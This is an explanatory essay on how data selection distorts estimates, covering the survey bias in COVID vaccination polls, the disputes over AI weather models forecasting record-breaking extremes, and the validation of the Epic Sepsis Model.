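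Suppose 250,000 of 255 million adults respond, half of all adults have had the vaccine, and $\rho$ is 0.01. Then $f$ is 0.00098, $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ is 31.9 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, so the error is $0.01\times31.9\times0.5=0.16$, or 16 percentage points. The survey's estimate would be 66% instead of 50%.

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample with the same average error. For small samples it is approximately

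$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^2},$$

which comes to 9.8 here. A quarter of a million answers would be worth about as much as ten from people picked at random. The real survey did no better: Bradley and colleagues put Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size below 10 in April 2021.

The correlation of 0.01 reflects a large difference in response rates, and is small mainly because hardly anyone takes part. In the example, 165,000 of the 127.5 million vaccinated adults respond, compared with 85,000 of the same number of unvaccinated adults, so vaccinated people are nearly twice as likely to respond. In a simple random sample of this population, $\rho$ would typically be about 0.00006, because chance alone decides who takes part.

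A larger sample recruited in the same way does not make the estimate more accurate. If Facebook invites twice as many people and both groups respond at the same rates as before, the estimate is still 66%. In the identity, the square root shrinks but $\rho$ grows to match. Only the margin of error changes. It would be 19 points with 25 respondents and 2.9 with 1,000, and it is 0.2 with 250,000. The interval with 25 respondents, 47% to 85%, would contain the true 50%, but the interval with 250,000 is 65.8% to 66.2%. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for the way more data make an analyst more certain of a wrong answer.

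The best-known example is from 1936, when the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed about 10 million ballots to people whose names came largely from telephone directories and car registrations. About 2.4 million came back, the equivalent of one voter in twenty. Of those, 41% were for Franklin Roosevelt, who won the election with 61% of the vote. Meng's formula gives this poll an effective sample size of about 6. George Gallup predicted Roosevelt's victory from a far smaller sample. For the 2016 election, Meng estimates a correlation of −0.005 between answering a large pre-election survey and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400 would.

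### What weighting can and cannot repair

Pollsters use importance weighting to correct for underrepresented groups. This works if, within each group, whether people respond is unrelated to what they would answer. Suppose half of all adults are graduates, and 70% of graduates and 40% of the others are vaccinated, so the true rate is 55%. If response rates differ only by education, weighting by education corrects the estimate. But if vaccinated people in each group are twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated people, the sample will show vaccination rates of 82% for graduates and 57% for the others. Weighting the two groups equally, to match their shares of the population, then gives an estimate of 70%, which is 15 points too high.

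Both problems affected the real surveys. Adults with no education beyond high school make up 39% of the population but only 21% of Delphi-Facebook's weighted sample. Weighting each education group by its share of the population would lower the survey's late-March estimate by about four points, but its state estimates were then 16 points too high on average. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points off in May.

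This may be because the surveys differed within education groups, and weighting by education cannot correct such differences. Among people who had not gone beyond high school, 40% of Delphi-Facebook's respondents and 39% of Household Pulse's reported a dose, compared with 28% in the Axios-Ipsos poll. The exact gap is uncertain because the Axios-Ipsos poll ended several days earlier and had only about 350 such people.

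Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to test how much the choice of weights mattered. The estimate rose from 36% to 37%, while Delphi-Facebook's for the same period was 46% and the CDC's count was 35%. So most of the difference came from how the surveys found their respondents. Ipsos's efforts to include people without internet access contributed a little. Only 21 of the 995 respondents had no access, and 13% of them had received a dose, compared with 37% of the rest. Leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point.

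Political views and rural residence are plausible sources of the remaining bias, since both are related to vaccination and to taking part in surveys. Neither large survey asked about political party, and the Census Bureau is not allowed to ask. A pollster who knows the true vaccination rate can weight responses by vaccination status, as one American panel began to do in June 2021. This makes the survey's vaccination rate match the true rate, but it can improve other estimates only to the extent that they are related to vaccination.

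Usually there is no official count to check a survey against. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates*, tried a method that needs only demographic totals for the population. It combines age, education and similar traits into a single predictor of vaccination, then compares the predictor's average among respondents with its average among all adults. A parameter $\phi$ sets how much the decision to respond depends on vaccination itself. At $\phi=0$, the decision depends only on demographics, and the method makes an ordinary demographic correction. At $\phi=1$, the decision depends only on the underlying tendency to get vaccinated, and the correction is larger. If the predictor's correlation with that tendency is 0.5, the correction to the average tendency is four times as large as at $\phi=0$.

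The survey data contain no information about $\phi$, so the method produces a range of estimates. Andridge found that, for both large surveys, the method would have revealed the direction of the error and given useful bounds on its size. However, it assumes that the hidden bias runs in the same direction as the visible one. If a survey had too many graduates but people who refused the vaccine were also especially likely to respond, the correction would make the estimate worse.

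### Are trends and comparisons still usable?

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied to an earlier version of the paper on behalf of the Delphi team. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination, but said they had built it for a different purpose, to detect sudden rises in COVID-19 symptoms in particular cities and counties. This requires many respondents and can succeed despite a bias, as long as the bias changes slowly. Bradley and colleagues pointed out that the team had nevertheless published national vaccination estimates. Reinhart and Tibshirani also suggested that some people may have misreported their vaccination status. The Axios-Ipsos poll asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" as one possible answer, which may have made it easier to avoid a false claim. If some people did misreport their status,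 the $\rho$ calculated from the total error reflects both false answers and selection.

Their best evidence is about comparisons between states. In late March the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate barely agreed with the CDC's. But few people were eligible then and the states had similar rates, so even a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By early May the states' rates differed more, and the rank correlation had reached 0.8. Bradley and colleagues report almost the same figure for May. The survey's effective sample size of 10 for the national rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it ranks states.

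The argument about trends is weaker. Reinhart and Tibshirani explain the growing error with a model in which people's willingness to respond never changes. Half the population responds at a rate of 2%. The other half responds at 0.5% and is half as likely to be vaccinated. When 20% of the first group and 10% of the second have had a dose, the true rate is 15% and the survey reports 18%. When those figures rise to 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey reports 72%. The error can therefore grow without the sample getting worse, but the survey still exaggerates every increase by a fifth.

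Yang, Dempsey and colleagues tested the claim on the American data from February to May 2021 in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024). For the vaccination rate, the median error was 13 points and the median effective sample size was 15. For the change from one week to the next, the median error was only 0.7 points and the effective sample size was about 10,000. This supports the Delphi team less clearly than it appears to, because the CDC's rate was rising by only about 3.6 points a week, so an error of 0.7 points is a fifth of the typical change. The effective sample size is large because small changes are hard to measure with any sample. Two random samples of 1,000 people would typically miss the weekly change by about 2 points.

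The weekly errors also add up. Over the whole period, the CDC's rate rose 46 points, from 16% to 62%, while the survey's rose 56 points, from 21% to 77%. The survey overstated the increase by about a fifth, as in Reinhart and Tibshirani's model. So it was better than a poll of 1,000 people for seeing whether vaccination was speeding up or slowing down, but it was not useful for measuring the campaign's total progress. Comparisons between groups were also inaccurate. Women were ahead of men by a median of 7 points in the CDC's data and 5 points in the survey.

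Researchers continue to use the data for comparisons of this kind. *A mathematical model of vaccine hesitancy* (2025) uses the survey's vaccination answers to study age and education groups, and notes that health-conscious people are more likely to take part. Bradley and colleagues argue that acknowledging this is not enough, and that anyone using an unrepresentative survey should give evidence that whatever distorted the sample is unrelated to the quantity under study.

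### Surveys in India and Germany

Facebook ran the same survey in India, where only about 40% of adults were active users. After weighting, 74% of the sample had been to college, compared with 13% of the population. Yang and colleagues found that the survey overstated vaccination by an average of 37 points in mid-2021, with a median effective sample size of 2. Yet $\rho$ was only half as large as in the United States, which they took to mean that selection bias was milder in India. That inference is doubtful because $\rho$ also depends on the share of the population sampled, which was far smaller in India. If respondents told the truth, the median figures imply that vaccinated adults in India were about six times as likely to end up in the weighted sample as unvaccinated ones, compared with 1.7 times in the United States.

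A random sample does not guarantee an accurate result either. An Indian telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week started from a random sample and had a response rate of 55%. After weighting, it matched the census closely on age, gender, education and rural residence, but still overstated vaccination by an average of 14 percentage points.

Such errors were common in German surveys. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (Von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 50 surveys from 2021 and 2022 with official figures. The median error was 9.8 percentage points for adults under 60, who were covered by 34 of the surveys, and 6.2 points for older people. Weighting helped in most cases, but only a little. It reduced the average error from 11 to 9 points in the younger group and from 7 to 6 in the older. The official figures may be somewhat too low, which would make the surveys' overestimates look larger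 than they were.

Surveys early in the campaign mostly underestimated vaccination, perhaps because the first people vaccinated included care-home residents and others whom surveys rarely reach. Later surveys mostly overestimated it, so correcting them for the error seen in the first months would have made them worse.

How surveys recruited people mattered here too, at least for adults under 60. Surveys that drew a random sample and let people respond in more than one way, such as on paper or online, had an average error of 4 points in that group. Web surveys without random sampling varied the most, with some among the most accurate of all and others far off.

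## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking events

The vaccine surveys had too few respondents of some kinds, but a weather archive can have no examples at all of an event, such as a heatwave hotter than any before it. This matters for new AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another. Conventional forecasts instead come from physics-based models, which solve equations for how the current state of the atmosphere will change. AI models are much faster, and often more accurate on ordinary weather. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

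Such averages provide little information about the rarest events, and record-breaking weather is much more common in a warming climate than it would be in a stable one. Researchers disagree about whether AI models can forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data. Most of these models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

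### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) made events unprecedented for an AI model by removing similar events from its training data. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. It takes a snapshot of the global atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead.

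Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. For one training set, Sun and colleagues removed every weather snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale, and a quarter of the data. Two other training sets lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. A control set lost a random quarter of the snapshots but kept all the strong cyclones, and a fifth set kept every snapshot. The team trained 25 models, five on each set, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

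The models trained without strong cyclones could not predict how strong Category 5 storms would become. They predicted the storms' paths about as well as the other models did, and matched them on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this failure. In 2023 the winds of Hurricane Lee rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on the complete and control sets showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, although about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 for all five days. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, these models predicted that the storm would weaken towards pressures in their training data.

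The control models did about as well as those trained on complete data, so the smaller training set does not explain the failure. In standard theory, this is a covariate shift without coverage, so giving rare events more weight in training cannot help, as Sun and colleagues point out.

The training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but what the models learned from them did not carry over to tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water vapour releases, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two.

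Learning partly carried over between oceans. The models trained without strong cyclones from just one basin predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as the models trained on complete data. Part of the remaining gap may be due to having fewer strong storms in the training data, since about half of those in the archive were in the western Pacific.

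### Records in 2018 and 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for unprecedented events in recent weather instead. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for every cell of a global grid and every calendar month. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. Over land, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Most of these were not independent, because a single heatwave can break the record in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

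The researchers compared GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models predicted wind better. For that year's record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The results for 2018 were similar.

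Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In the University of Geneva press release *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compared this problem to an "implicit ceiling" at the most extreme values of the past. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

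### Why a perfect forecast can look too cautious

Two studies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler et al., 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026). They object that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single number, which is an average of the possible outcomes because the models are trained on squared error. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 42 °C and an 80% chance of reaching 38 °C. The best forecast under squared error is 38.8 °C, so a model trained this way would never predict a record on such days, although one in five of them will bring one. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it can show 42 °C. An AI model may therefore forecast fewer records than HRES even if it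 has learned the odds exactly.

Their other objection concerns the choice of cases. Let $Y$ be how far the temperature departs from normal, and suppose it is the sum of a signal $S$ that the forecaster can know and a noise $N$ that nobody can predict. The two are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and equal variance. The best forecast is $S$, which is right on average over all days. Now keep only the days that turned out 3 units above normal. Since signal and noise vary equally, each contributed half of the total on average:

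$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid Y=3]=\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_N^2}\cdot 3=1.5 .$$

The perfect forecast is too low by 1.5 on these days and by 2 on days that turned out 4 units above normal. Its error grows in proportion to how extreme the day was, which resembles the pattern that Zhang and colleagues attributed to a ceiling. But this forecast has no ceiling, and on days when it predicts 3, the outcomes average 3.

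Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general version that does not assume Gaussian distributions. The ideal forecast is the mean of all possible outcomes, given what the forecaster knows. If only outcomes above a threshold are kept, their mean is higher than the forecast because the lower outcomes have been removed. Raising the threshold removes more low outcomes, so the gap widens or stays the same. Real curves pool many places and dates, so they may not follow this pattern exactly.

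Both arguments explain why the AI models' forecasts were too low, but neither fully explains why HRES did better. Suppose a single simulation contains the same signal as the average forecast, plus random noise unrelated to the noise in the real weather. If signal and noise each have variance 1, the simulation's forecasts also average 1.5 units above normal on days that turn out 3 units above normal. But its typical error on those days is 1.9 units, compared with 1.7 for the average forecast, because its noise adds to the error. So HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have had more information about these events, predicted extremes too often, or shared errors with the data used to check it.

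To address the selection problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also tested cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record. HRES still did better. This result is stronger evidence for their view than the main comparison, because selecting on forecasts should favour a model that predicts averages. In the example above, the outcome averages only 1.5 when the simulation predicts 3.

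### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is proper. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. On a day with a 20% chance of a record, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the record falls and 0.04 if it does not, or 0.16 on average. A forecast of 100% averages 0.80, and a forecast of 0% averages 0.20. But if we score only the days when a record fell, the 20% forecast gets 0.64 and the 100% forecast gets a perfect 0.

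To include the size of a record as well as its occurrence, the October studies use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. With $F(z)$ as the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and $u$ as the old record, it is

$$\int_u^{\infty}\left[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\right]^2\,dz ,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every threshold above the record. Days without a record still count, because a forecast then pays for any probability it placed above $u$. In the example, the honest forecast gives an 80% chance of staying below any temperature between 40 and 42. It scores $0.64\times2=1.28$ if the day reaches 42 and $0.04\times2=0.08$ if it reaches 38, which averages 0.32. A single forecast of 38.8 averages 0.40, and a single forecast of 42 averages 1.60.

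*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score matters. Zhang, the second author, also led the study that started the dispute. The team tested HRES and three AI models on the same records from 2022, against the same data. In the table, "missed" is the share of actual records that a model did not forecast, and "false alarms" is the share of its forecast records that did not happen.

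| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred. It generally ranked first when Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only on actual records, but last at longer lead times when they used a version of squared error that covers everything above the record, including false alarms. That version is also biased, since it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, which may be the wrong trade-off for a heat warning.

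They also corrected each model's forecasts statistically before scoring them, to see how much useful information the forecasts contained. The differences mostly shrank, HRES no longer led consistently, and only Pangu-Weather was clearly behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same kind of correction and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings, even at record thresholds. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that these corrections are fitted to the same data used to score them, so the results show a forecast's potential rather than what a weather service would get in practice.

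### Probabilistic models on the records of 2022

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread represents the uncertainty. ECMWF does the same with its physics-based model by running it 50 times from slightly different starting states. Comparing an AI ensemble with a physics-based one avoids the mismatch between an average and a single simulation.

Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead, from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and two Google AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier.

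These figures also come from cases selected by their outcomes, so an ensemble could do well on them simply by spreading its forecasts too widely. But the AI ensembles also did better on proper scores. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for records by 24%, and GenCast by 21%. WeatherNext 2 was also well calibrated. Records occurred about as often as it forecast, but 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble forecast.

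Much of that ensemble's weakness came from its forecasts being too cool and too close together, which weather services routinely correct. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, only 9–16% of the records exceeded every member's forecast. The corrected ensemble forecast too many records, but its Brier score was 14% better than before the correction. Both AI models still scored better.

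Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on record heat, cold and wind, from two to ten days ahead. They also raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps scaled to each place's year-to-year variability. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on the threshold-weighted score, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the four were 16–19% better two days ahead, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

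For heat, the gains grew as the threshold rose. Forecasts made two days ahead showed gains of 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the old record, although the year had only 28 such cases, some probably from the same heatwave. For wind, the gains shrank or disappeared at higher thresholds and longer lead times. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and a model named U-Cast scored about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed the ensemble throughout.

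A model can score better overall yet do worse at forecasting the records that happened. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred and it had rightly given one a lower probability. On the records that did occur, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and on the 28 most extreme cases they were 18% worse. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it doesn't show that a model can predict how hot an unprecedented day will be. The evidence is better for cold, where WeatherNext 2's loss on the 203 most extreme cases was about half the ensemble's.

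### Which data count as the truth

No instrument measures the temperature in every cell of a global grid, so researchers check forecasts against reconstructions. One of these, ERA5, has a resolution of about 31 km. The main alternative, HRES-fc0, is the starting state of each HRES forecast, and in 2022 it had a resolution of about 9 km. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records over land that year in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Some of the disagreement is in mountainous areas, where ERA5 smooths out the terrain.

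These differences can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the AI models and the year that Zhang and colleagues had studied, using a coarser grid. For two-day forecasts of heat records identified with ERA5, HRES had a typical error of 2.3 degrees against ERA5 but 0.9 degrees against HRES-fc0, while GraphCast's error was 1.4 degrees against either. The forecasts and selected events were the same in both comparisons. The ranking also reversed across ordinary days and in cases where both models had forecast a record, so selecting on outcomes did not cause the reversal. Zhang and colleagues had mainly judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to HRES-fc0 against those data. HRES still performed better, but HRES-fc0 comes from HRES's own forecasting system.

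The replies have the same problem. Wessel and colleagues evaluated their main results against HRES-fc0, to which WeatherNext 2 had been adapted. Against ERA5, its advantage on record heat became inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. For Van Velthoven and colleagues' models that were trained only on ERA5, the gain at the heat-record threshold mostly became negative against HRES-fc0, but it usually became positive again at higher thresholds.

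Weather station measurements offer a more independent check, although both reconstructions use them. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that 50–52% of heat records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles had forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was better than the physics-based ensemble's by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half. The AI models still performed better, but by a smaller margin than in the comparison with HRES-fc0.

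The original finding holds up best for wind. HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records whichever data defined the records or measured the errors. Overforecasting may partly explain this, since two days ahead HRES predicted 4,438 wind records, while ERA5 had 2,676. But it cannot explain HRES's lead when measured against HRES-fc0, which had 5,096 records. In that comparison, GraphCast's typical error was 18% larger than HRES's over all cases, but 51% larger on records.

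### What remains of the extrapolation problem

This dispute has little effect on the cyclone experiment. Sun and colleagues also chose their test storms by outcome, but they compared models on the same storms, so the selection affected the control models as much as the models trained without strong cyclones. The difference between them therefore comes from the missing training data. However, the experiment covers only one early model and one kind of event, and they acknowledge that other extremes may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

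A model's success in forecasting local records doesn't show that it could forecast an event without precedent anywhere. A record temperature for March can be ordinary in July, and a record for London may be common in Madrid, so a global model's training data includes such temperatures, though perhaps not under the same conditions. Messori and colleagues describe the rain that fell on Dubai in 2024, which was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead, probably because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. FourCastNet could likewise learn about Pacific cyclones from those in other oceans.

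Wessel and colleagues defined records by the period from 1979 to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the supposed records of 2022 may therefore have been within the range of its training data. Aurora was also trained on data from after the baseline, covering 2018 to 2020. Van Velthoven and colleagues extended their baseline to 2021, and the gains for heat and cold remained. The training data for their other three models ended in 2018 or 2019, so the same threshold was not equally far beyond each model's training data.

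AI models can outperform the physics-based ensemble without extrapolating well. All the percentages in the October studies are relative to that ensemble, and part of the AI models' growing advantage on extreme heat arose because the ensemble did badly. The ensemble predicted the most extreme heat cases more than eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but indicate that such limits do not currently make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones.

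Messori and colleagues, whose review covers only peer-reviewed work, still find that physics-based models have the advantage on records, but note that almost all of those evaluations used AI models that predict a single average. They report that combining the two approaches gives some of the most consistent improvements. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the conditions at its borders, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model did. Physics-based models could also supply the missing training cases by simulating cyclones stronger than any on record. Sun and colleagues consider this more promising than reweighting, though it is not yet clear how to insert such storms into realistic global weather. To test the newer models more directly, researchers could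 retrain a probabilistic one without the strongest events, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet, and check what probability it gives those events.

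## The Epic Sepsis Model in hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Doctors order tests and drugs for the illnesses they suspect, so hospital records depend partly on what they expect. This affects both the training and the testing of the model.

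Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. Its sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs such as age, laboratory results and medication. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

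### Measuring the model's accuracy

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The hospital sent alerts at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommends. The published figures imply the following counts:

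| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual cases that a model flags. Here it was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%, so the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are actual cases, which was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%. The model classified 80% of patients correctly, but a model that never sent an alert would have classified 93% correctly, because that share of patients did not have sepsis.

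Sensitivity and positive predictive value change with the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(S_1>S_0)+\tfrac12\Pr(S_1=S_0),$$

where $S_1$ is the score of the case and $S_0$ that of the non-case. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 5, and three without it score 7, 3 and 2. Of the six possible pairs, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

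### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports the company's view that a higher threshold would suit ordinary doctors and nurses, and that each hospital has to balance false alarms against missed cases. This answers the complaint about false alarms, but a higher threshold would miss even more cases than the two-thirds missed at the lower one. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on it. Higher thresholds also delay the alert. EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, reported on a study of thresholds from 8 to 10, in which clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold.

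Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. It said the model would probably have identified them in real time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed still got antibiotics in time, which leaves about 680 who did not. In total, roughly 870 patients did not get antibiotics in time. The model flagged 21% of them, compared with 39% of the patients who did, so it did worse on the patients who most needed a warning. Finding the 183 took 6,971 alerts, or 38 per patient.

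The evidence on whether the alerts helped patients is mixed. Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients whose doctors could see the alerts got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. Another study found no improvement in how quickly patients got antibiotics. An alert that comes after a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis might still help, for example by speeding up treatment, but it would be a reminder rather than a prediction.

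### Billing codes, antibiotics and few development sites

Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, attributed the gap in AUROC mainly to how Epic had defined sepsis. He said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted patients as cases if the hospital billed for sepsis. Billing codes are a proxy for sepsis, and their use varies between hospitals and departments. Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when, although clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the CDC and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different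 definition.

The second possible cause is that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics, which raises the model's score at 2:15. At 2:55, laboratory results show organ damage, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation would count this as a prediction made 40 minutes ahead, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis 15 minutes before the score rose.

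*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The researchers represented each stay by the model's highest score and varied the point in the stay after which scores no longer counted.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
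|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first two results come from the same model and the same patients, yet they differ by more than Epic's figures differ from the Michigan study's. A different choice of onset could therefore have produced the gap between Epic and Michigan even without any difference between the hospitals. In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so staff would have found about as many cases by checking the same number of patients at random. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Where they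 ordered antibiotics, the median order came 55 minutes before that point.

Part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from having less information early in a stay, when records held a median of 22 orders, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate this from the effect of clinicians' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, so only the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop suggests that it relied on orders.

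Using the highest score also distorts the comparison, because a longer stay gives a patient more chances of a high score. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours and the others 86, so counting every score up to discharge would give even a model with random scores an AUROC above 0.5. Cutting off the sepsis patients' scores after the first few hours lowers the AUROC instead. An AUROC of 0.47 is therefore consistent with the model having a little predictive power before clinicians acted, but not much.

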